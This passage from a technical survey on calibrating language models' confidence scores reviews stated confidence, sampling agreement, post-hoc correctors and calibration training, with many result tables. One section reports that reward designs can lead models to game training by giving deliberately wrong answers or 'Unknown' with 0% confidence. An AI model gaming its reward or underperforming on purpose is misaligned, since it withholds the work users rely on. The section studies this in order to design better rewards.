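| Tested on | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
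|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times that of the model trained on all four tasks. So good ranking can carry over to a new kind of question even when calibration doesn't. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model's scores were uniformly low, and a constant score of 0.5 would have had a better Brier score.

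P(IK) could be useful for deciding whether to look something up before answering, and it rose when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer. Users cannot rely on it to choose between two answers to the same question, because it is a score for the question as a whole. It can also be high without any knowledge, as when a question asks for a composite number between 1 and 100 and random guessing succeeds about three quarters of the time.

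### What changed with chat models

Tian and colleagues tested stated confidence on chat models in 2023. The table shows ChatGPT's ECE on TriviaQA, on SciQ (science exam questions) and on TruthfulQA:

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), from repeated verdicts | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
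| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Stated confidence had the lowest error on all three datasets, and asking for four guesses helped most on the two harder ones. Reasoning step by step before answering did not consistently help. When ChatGPT gave a single guess, asking for the probability in a second round roughly doubled the error on TriviaQA, to 0.131, but it made almost no difference when ChatGPT gave two guesses.

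In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found less favourable results on eight datasets, including commonsense, arithmetic, law and ethics questions. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not their answers were right. GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3.5 did worse, at 0.377 and 0.551.

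With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of GSM8K problems and gave 100% confidence for every answer. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but the scores could not help anyone find the mistakes because right and wrong answers had the same score.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA and found that answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, but that every model consistently overstated its confidence. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. When they instead measured confidence by asking each question 100 times, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched its accuracy.

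Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, measured an ECE of 0.450 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA and about 0.80 for three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. In one example, a model answered the Rosenblatt question with "Geoffrey Hinton" and stated a confidence of 93%.

Chhikara also turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test by adding three wrong options to each right answer. GPT-4o's ECE fell to 0.037, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. If most of the original error was overconfidence, its average confidence was close to 80% on both versions, so ECE fell because the questions were easier, and the drop doesn't show that GPT-4o had become much better at judging its knowledge.

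### Too confident on hard questions, not confident enough on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six question sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law-school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. They were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. The only exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

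Comparing question sets in this way can mislead when researchers call a test hard because models did badly on it, since bad luck or a faulty test will then make the questions look hard and the models look overconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which they set the difficulty themselves. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It predicts the age at death and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables.

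| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' confidence rose by only 46 points between the hardest and easiest versions, while the true probability rose by 82. Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people, and any confidence score that tracks accuracy only loosely will tend to produce it. Developers therefore can't correct overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because that would worsen underconfidence on easy questions.

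Models trained to reason were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The average correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The two groups predicted ages about equally well, so the difference wasn't due to better knowledge of lifespans. Writing out the steps doesn't explain it by itself either, because the prompt asked all the models to do that.

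Model size and age could still explain some of the gap, since the chat group included small and older models such as Claude Haiku 3, which stated 80% confidence on average and achieved 53% accuracy. But the gap also appears between two models from the same developer, DeepSeek-R1 (ECE 0.031) and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 (0.124). Reasoning may help less with a question about an obscure award, which depends on recalling one fact correctly, than with LifeEval, where a model can work out the probability from general statistics. The other five question sets were mostly multiple choice or true-or-false.

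### Calibration figures for current models

The most useful public record for newer models is the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Each model states a confidence with its answer, and the leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. This error is never lower than ECE on the same bins.

In late 2026, the leading model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. Models with less than 6% accuracy had errors between 76 and 89. A *Humanity's Last Exam* wiki article gives Scale's figures for several well-known models as of February 2026:

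| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

Much of the improvement could come from higher accuracy alone. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 85 points if it gets 5% of the questions right and 35 points if it gets 55% right, although its judgement of its own answers hasn't changed.

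Comparing models with equal accuracy avoids this problem. The second and third models on Scale's leaderboard both answered about 46.5% of the questions correctly, but one had a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than this error, so the model with an error of 20 stated an average confidence of at most about 67%. Another model, with 20% accuracy, had an error of 34, lower than the top model's. Developers can evidently build models that state lower confidence on questions they can't answer, but more capable models don't always do so.

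HLE-Verified found that some of the exam's answer keys are wrong, which inflates these errors. The question writers also kept only questions that several earlier models had failed, so the figures are a poor guide to errors on everyday questions.

Developers' reports rarely include calibration figures, but some describe related behaviour. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. These findings don't measure how often answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right.

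### A small study in which stated confidence won

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues compared three confidence scores on 100 TriviaQA questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, reported P(True) for that answer in a second call, and then answered the question three more times. The agreement score was the share of these three answers that matched the first one. The researchers also tried the average of stated confidence and agreement.

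Their hand check of the grades corrected four for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet. With one disputed question dropped, nine of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors remained, and eight of Sonnet's 12. The results for the other 99 questions were:

| Model | Score | Brier | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Stated confidence | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek | P(True) | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.012 |
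| DeepSeek | Agreement | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.046 |
| DeepSeek | Average | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.973 | 0.007 |
| Sonnet | Stated confidence | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 | 0.009 |
| Sonnet | P(True) | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 | 0.007 |
| Sonnet | Agreement | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | Average | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.926 | 0.010 |

Stated confidence clearly beat agreement for both models. It also beat a constant score equal to the model's accuracy, which would have a Brier score of 0.083 for DeepSeek and 0.074 for Sonnet. DeepSeek's P(True) and Sonnet's agreement score did not beat the constant score. DeepSeek's P(True) was too low, averaging 0.776 against an accuracy of 0.909. For Sonnet, P(True) ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did.

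Agreement did badly mainly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples supported four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. Even if the samples had also supported every right answer, agreement's AUROC for DeepSeek could not have exceeded 0.78. DeepSeek's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956, which is possible only if every wrong answer, including the repeated ones, ranked below at least about 60% of the right answers.

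These results are uncertain because there were so few mistakes. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so a single confident mistake could have lowered that AUROC by as much as 0.11. The study's bootstrap intervals for the effect of averaging the two scores all include zero.

Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and asked for P(True) in two other ways. One prompt asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If a developer showed only answers that scored at least 0.8, changing the prompt would have reversed the decision for four to nine of the 99 answers. Random variation between calls may explain some of Sonnet's changes, but DeepSeek ran at temperature 0, so its changes more likely came from the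 prompt.

A threshold therefore works only with the prompt the developer used to choose it. The prompt also affected ranking. The 0-to-100 version raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927.

In another test, DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Its confidence averaged 0.919 on the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.830 on the five that Wikipedia contradicted. Five false claims are too few for a reliable estimate, but few readers would have doubted a claim given a confidence of 0.83.

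### Why other studies favour repeated sampling

Larger studies have mostly found agreement among sampled answers to be a better score than stated confidence. For GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.730 for agreement among five samples and 0.564 for stated confidence. Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that agreement usually had the lower ECE.

Part of the disagreement comes from question difficulty. A model that habitually states 90% or 95% confidence will look well calibrated on TriviaQA, where both models in Meyer et al. were right more than 90% of the time. The same habit produces a very large calibration error on the harder SimpleQA. But difficulty can't explain the high AUROC, because always stating the same number would give an AUROC of 0.5.

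How well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones depends more on the kind of mistake. Calculation errors tend to give a different wrong number each time, while a false belief about a boxer gives the same wrong name. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, using agreement among repeated answers raised AUROC on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, from 0.548 to 0.927. Most of agreement's advantage over a single prompt that asks for several guesses came from this dataset. On the other four, agreement averages 0.681 and the single prompt averages 0.669.

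Newer models also seem to state more informative confidence. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was barely better than chance at finding mistakes, whereas the confidence stated by the two 2026 models ranked their answers well. However, no study here tested old and new models on the same questions, so the easier dataset may explain part of the difference.

Meyer and colleagues also put agreement between samples at a disadvantage. Three samples allow only four possible scores, and their program matched answers by text and listed aliases, so it could have counted the same answer in different wording as disagreement. The grading audit removed about a third of the apparent errors, so studies without one may instead make stated confidence look worse than it is.

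Finally, whether stated confidence or agreement among samples does better can depend on whether researchers measure calibration or ranking. On TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for agreement among ten samples. But when they ordered the answers by confidence and measured accuracy at each level of coverage, agreement did slightly better, with an area under the curve of 0.950 against 0.937. For Claude 1, agreement had a larger advantage in ranking, 0.915 against 0.839, although stated confidence again had the lower ECE.

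Developers can combine the two. Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 five times for several guesses, then estimated each answer's probability from how often it ranked above the others. Across six datasets, average ECE fell from 0.120 for plain agreement to 0.069, but average AUROC rose only from 0.669 to 0.676. Meyer and colleagues tried a simple average, which seemed to improve DeepSeek's ranking but worsen Sonnet's, so developers should test any combination on the model that will use it.

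## Correcting scores with labelled answers, and training models to give better ones

Badly calibrated scores can still be useful if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A developer with a few hundred graded answers can work out how often answers with each score are right and replace the score with that figure. This won't help much if the raw scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The developer then needs more information about each question, or a model trained to give better scores.

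### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and binning

Platt scaling passes each raw score s through an S-shaped curve:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The developer grades a set of answers that is separate from the test set, then picks the values of a and b that give the lowest average log loss on the graded answers.

Suppose a model gives only two confidence scores, 0.95 and 0.70. In a graded set with 100 answers at each score, 60 of the answers scored 0.95 are right, and 30 of those scored 0.70 are right. The curve has two parameters, so it can match both accuracies exactly, with a = 5.01 and b = −4.36. It maps 0.95 to 0.60 and 0.70 to 0.30. If the model later gives a score of 0.85, which doesn't appear in the graded set, the curve maps it to 0.48.

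| Scores on the 200 graded answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.375 | 0.366 | 0.65 |
| After Platt scaling | 0 | 0.225 | 0.65 |

The corrected scores also beat a constant score of 0.45, which would have a Brier score of 0.248. On new answers the ECE would be above 0, because 60 out of 100 is only an estimate.

AUROC doesn't change because it depends only on which of two answers has the higher score. If a is positive, the curve is strictly increasing, so the answer that scored higher before the correction still scores higher afterwards. The risk-coverage curve stays the same for the same reason. Platt scaling can therefore make a score of 0.6 mean 60%, but a developer who shows only the top-scoring half of the answers will show exactly the same answers as before. (If a comes out negative, higher raw scores went with lower accuracy, and the correction reverses the ranking.)

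An S-shaped curve may fit badly. Binning makes no assumption about the shape: it groups answers with similar scores and replaces each score with its group's accuracy. Suppose there are 50 graded answers at each of four scores:

| Raw score | Right answers out of 50 | Binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 22 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

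Binning gives answers scored 0.7 a higher probability than answers scored 0.8. This is probably due to chance, since an accuracy measured on 50 answers has a standard error of about 0.07. Isotonic regression prevents such reversals by fitting the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. It merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order, so the two middle groups both get 40/100. Merging creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly, but it never ranks a lower raw score above a higher one.

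With a few hundred labels, Platt scaling is usually the safest of these methods because it estimates only two parameters. Isotonic regression fits a step function with no fixed number of steps, so it needs more labels to avoid fitting noise.

### Correctors that look at the question

A corrector needs information besides the raw score to improve the ranking of answers. With that information, it can give different probabilities to two answers that both scored 0.8.

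Jiang and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests. They gave the trees the model's confidence, the entropy of its probabilities over the candidate answers, the lengths of the input and output, and a measure of how unusual the input text was. They fitted the trees on some datasets and tested them on others. On questions answered with a span of text, the trees lowered ECE from 0.114 to 0.103, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.107. Temperature scaling did better on both multiple-choice collections, with an ECE of 0.075 against 0.088 on the harder one. The extra features did little to improve calibration, and without AUROC figures it's unclear whether they helped rank correct answers above wrong ones.

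A richer description of the question helped more. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, averaged the question-answering model's final-layer activations over the words of its input and gave these averages to boosted trees along with the model's own scores. They tested this on Natural Questions with two systems. One retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages and extracted an answer span, and the other, a small T5 model, generated an answer without retrieving any passages.

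| System | Accuracy | Corrector's input | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves passages | 41.0% | Model's scores | 0.745 | 28.9% |
| Retrieves passages | 41.0% | Scores and activations | 0.787 | 30.5% |
| Answers from memory | 25.5% | Answer's probability | 0.866 | 10.4% |
| Answers from memory | 25.5% | Probability and activations | 0.929 | 11.3% |

The last column is the share of questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right. It rose by less than two points for each system. A perfect ranking would let the memory-only system answer 32% of the questions, so even at an AUROC of 0.929, many right answers were still mixed in with wrong ones near the top of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues report no ECE, so these results only concern ranking.

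They also trained a corrector with no access to the question-answering model's internals. It used BERT, an older general-purpose language model, to read each question and its passage, and learned from a few thousand graded answers. It correctly predicted whether an answer was right in 63.5% of cases, compared with 58.2% for a corrector that used only the model's confidence and 65.8% for one that used the model's activations. Much of the information the activations add may be about how hard the question looks, which a developer can estimate even for a commercial model that returns only text.

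These gains shrank on unfamiliar questions. In one test, the passages contained an added sentence meant to mislead the model. A corrector trained on such passages reached an AUROC of 0.635 with activations and hand-picked features together, and 0.537 with the features alone. One trained on ordinary datasets reached 0.543 and 0.522.

### Classifiers on internal activations

A simpler corrector is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and turns the sum into a probability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared a probe with a much larger classifier. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The probe used the model's final-layer activations as input. For the classifier, they fine-tuned a second 7-billion-parameter model to take the question and the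 first model's reasoning and output the probability that the answer was right.

On HotpotQA, the probe had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55, and its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than that of a constant score. The classifier did better, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On six other datasets, the classifier's average ECE rose to 0.24 and the probe's to 0.38.

A low ECE on a single unfamiliar dataset can be misleading. A version of the large classifier trained to minimise the Brier score had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA. But on GSM8K, where the model solved 80% of the problems, the classifier's ECE was 0.63, which is possible only if many of its scores were far too low. Low scores can still give a low ECE on SimpleQA, because the model answered only 12.4% of the questions correctly. The classifier's Brier score there was 0.11, the same as would result from giving every answer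 a score of 0.124.

### Correcting each group separately

A developer who knows which kinds of question the model gets wrong more often can fit a separate correction for each. The earlier system scores every answer 0.8 but is right 65% of the time on geography and 95% on politics. A single Platt curve leaves every score at 0.8, because that is the overall accuracy. Separate corrections change the scores to 0.65 for geography and 0.95 for politics. The Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.138, and AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.73 because politics answers now rank above geography answers. The ranking within each subject does not change.

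Small groups make the separate estimates unreliable. A common solution is to pull each group's accuracy towards the overall figure:

corrected accuracy = (right answers in group + m × overall accuracy) / (answers in group + m)

If the overall accuracy is 0.8 and m is 20, a group with 4 right answers out of 10 gets an estimated accuracy of (4 + 16) / 30 = 0.67 instead of 0.4. A group with 400 right out of 1,000 gets 0.41. The developer can pick the m that gives the lowest log loss on graded answers not used for the estimates. The same idea works for Platt scaling, where it pulls each group's a and b towards shared values.

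The group-wise correction that Manggala and colleagues tested on Mistral clearly beat a single Platt curve, but its error was still too high for users to rely on the scores as probabilities.

### Why a Brier-style reward favours the true probability

A developer who can train the model may be able to improve its stated confidence scores. Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and stating 100% confidence every time doesn't reduce the reward.

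Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected value of z is p, and the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so:

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

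For any answer, the reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If Sugeno has a probability of 0.5 and Hinton 0.3, their highest possible rewards are 0.25 and 0.09.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get the highest possible reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Doubling the penalty in the combined reward also makes a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt on hard questions. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt at several values of p. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence always gets 0.

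| Reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |

With the doubled penalty, a model should give up on any question where its best answer has less than an even chance.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do learn to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions, with two of the supplied paragraphs removed at random. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% with a plain correctness reward, 20.3% with the single penalty and 9.6% with the doubled one. On the easiest questions, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy proportionally much less, from 62.7% to 53.0%.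 Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

The effect is hard to predict. The doubled penalty did almost no damage on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Even a reward with the right incentives can give poor results in training. Using one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove to be safe reduced accuracy on the easier problems in the second set from 53% to 33%.

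Log loss is riskier than the Brier penalty because it has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues show that no fixed correctness reward can always outweigh it. In a guessing game they designed to be very uncertain, a model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. On HotpotQA it behaved normally, but its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR.

### What RLCR improved

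For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score. The researchers then tested it on HotpotQA questions with all the necessary paragraphs, and on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

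| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus large classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

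RLCR improved both calibration and ranking, and the 0.9-point difference in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error. But its advantage over a constant score was modest. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, and always stating 62% confidence would have given about 0.235.

The two unfamiliar datasets closest to open-domain question answering gave very different results. The model had no documents for either:

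| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Before training | 57.8% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | Correctness reward | 62.2% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| TriviaQA | RLCR | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | Before training | 13.5% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| SimpleQA | Correctness reward | 12.4% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| SimpleQA | RLCR | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 |

On TriviaQA the scores became well calibrated and fairly informative. On SimpleQA they were much lower than before but still far too high. When both were asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model named the wrong person with 25% confidence, and the model trained only for correctness named a different wrong person with 100% confidence.

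RLCR also gave worse calibration on some datasets, which the averages across datasets don't show. On CommonsenseQA, both models got about 91% right, but ECE was 0.09 with the correctness reward and 0.30 with RLCR. The model trained with the correctness reward was overconfident, but it looked calibrated there because the questions were easy.

The choice of training questions affected how well the improvement carried over. When the researchers trained on maths problems instead, RLCR's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.54 and its AUROC was 0.52. On maths problems, the separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, and the two had the same ECE. So RLCR isn't always better than using a second model, but it doesn't require running one.

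The researchers also tested whether the written analysis caused the gains. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03, and responses were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58.

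### Does calibration training cost accuracy?

The expected reward shows that accuracy and calibration don't conflict for a model that has learned perfectly, but they can still interfere with each other during training. Suppose a model writes four responses to a question, all of them right, and states a confidence of 0.9 in three and 0.3 in the fourth. The first three each get a reward of 0.99 and the fourth gets 0.51. Because the fourth response's reward is below the group's average, training makes all of its text less likely, including the reasoning that led to the right answer.

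Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, avoid this by giving each part of the response its own reward. The reasoning and answer are rewarded only for correctness. The confidence is rewarded for being close to a target, which mixes the grade of that answer with the share of right answers among all the responses to the question. They call this method DCPO, and tested it by training Qwen3-8B on maths problems. The results are averages over five test sets:

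| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, no confidence requested | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness reward, confidence requested | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

(The ECE in the first row is for confidence based on token probabilities.)

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLCR trades accuracy for calibration. But most of the accuracy gap between RLCR and the first row also appears when a model trained only for correctness has to state its confidence. Compared with that model, RLCR lost 0.9 points on average. The largest loss was on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, or by about two problems out of 30. On one code benchmark, accuracy was 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% with the correctness reward, so some loss on hard tasks seems likely.

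DCPO's reward is flawed too, because using the absolute distance from the target can encourage overconfidence. Suppose 70% of the responses to a question are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right gets the best average reward by stating a confidence of 0.85, although its probability of being right is 0.70. DCPO still had the lowest ECE in these tests, but a squared distance would remove the incentive to overstate.

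Training the confidence only after the model has finished learning to answer also protects accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA and got 62.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.08. But the AUROC was 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, so the model had learned little more than to state its average accuracy.

### When the model uses only a few numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model writes, so if a model almost never states 30% confidence, there are few such responses to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this limit in RLCR and similar methods.

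*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how varied models' stated scores were on maths and code. Whether models were trained with the correctness reward, RLCR or DCPO, their scores were only as varied as if they had used fewer than ten values equally often, so many right and wrong answers shared the same score. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found that RLCR's scores spread over most of the range from 0 to 1.

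Fan and colleagues' alternative, CREDO, doesn't have the model write a number. They reserve two tokens, H for high and L for low, and calculate the confidence from their probabilities at the end of the response:

confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

A score calculated from token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. It also makes training more direct, because researchers can calculate exactly how a small change to the model would change the squared error. With a written number, they have to estimate this from the rewards of sampled responses. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than RLCR and DCPO on maths and code. However, users of a text-only service could see the score only if the provider calculated it for them.

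In *RL-ARC* (2026), the model still writes its confidence as a number, but it does so during its reasoning as well as for its final answer. Training uses the confidence from both stages.

### Fine-tuning on a target score

Developers can also train a model to give better scores by fine-tuning it on examples, without rewards. When there is a list of candidate answers, they can train the model to score the right one above the others. Jiang and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter model, and its ECE on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions fell from 0.095 to 0.057 with no loss of accuracy. On questions answered with a span of text, ECE barely changed.

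For open answers, the developer needs a target number for each example. One option is to sample 20 answers to a question, grade them, and train the model to output the share that were right. But right and wrong answers to the same question then have the same target, so the model learns to score the question rather than the answer, as with P(IK). In a related result, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.209 when Ma and colleagues removed individual grades from DCPO's target.

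A model can also be trained to predict an internal signal, such as the agreement among its own sampled answers. This needs no graded answers, and the trained model can give a confidence score in one response instead of ten or twenty. However, agreement is too high when a model repeats the same mistake, and the trained model would be just as overconfident.

Fine-tuning on examples can also damage other abilities. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 500 sample analyses, written mostly by DeepSeek-R1, before training it on maths. The extra step raised AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so this formatting error caused most of the loss.

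### New questions, new models and the cost of labels

The methods need very different amounts of data. Two hundred graded answers are enough to fit a rough Platt curve and to estimate overall accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. The correctors by Zhang and colleagues used a few thousand answers or more. RLCR used 20,000 questions with 32 responses each, which is practical only with automatic grading.

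A model trained with exact-match grading learns the probability that its answer will pass the grader, which may be well below the probability that a person would accept it. Damani and colleagues used exact match during training on HotpotQA. In one of their examples, the reference answer for an actor's nationality is "Lithuanian-born French", and the model answers "French" with a confidence of 0.4. Exact match marks this wrong, so a reward based on it favours an even lower confidence.

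All these corrections can fail when the questions change. Jiang and colleagues found that a temperature of 1.35 worked best on the datasets they used for fitting, but 1.13 would have been best on the test datasets. The higher temperature flattened the scores too much and made the model underconfident in its strongest answers.

If the new questions differ mainly in how often the model is right, a developer can adjust the old correction without refitting it:

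new odds = old odds × (new accuracy odds / old accuracy odds)

Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Suppose a corrected score of 0.8 was accurate when the system got 60% of questions right, and accuracy then falls to 30%. The system's overall odds fall from 1.5 to 0.429, so the odds for that score fall from 4 to 4 × 0.429 / 1.5 = 1.14, which is a probability of 0.53. The developer only has to measure the new accuracy, which 100 graded answers would give to within about 9 points. The formula assumes that right answers and wrong answers each get the same spread of raw scores as before, which is doubtful if the new questions tend to produce confident mistakes.

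A new model or prompt needs a new correction, because the same stated 90% may correspond to a different accuracy. For Platt scaling, this means running the old questions again, grading the new answers and fitting two numbers. A probe has to be retrained from scratch, because the new model's activations have different meanings. Calibration training is harder still to repeat. The experiments on RLCR, DCPO and CREDO all used models whose weights the researchers could change, but most users of commercial models can only correct the scores afterwards.

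Such a correction can also be applied after calibration training. On SimpleQA, a Platt curve fitted to a few hundred graded answers could remove most of RLCR's remaining ECE of 0.34, but it would leave the AUROC at 0.60.

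## Systems that retrieve evidence before answering

When a system searches before it answers, the search can miss the evidence or the reader model can misinterpret the results. Dhuliawala and colleagues were the first to calibrate such systems as a whole, for both open-domain question answering and claim verification. They could correct both the retriever's relevance scores and the reader's confidence. Newer search agents are language models that query a search engine and read the results, and their developers often have only the model's stated confidence to work with.

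### The probability of an answer across document sets

The probability of an answer is a weighted average of the reader's probabilities for that answer given each document set the retriever might return, where each weight is the chance of retrieving that set.

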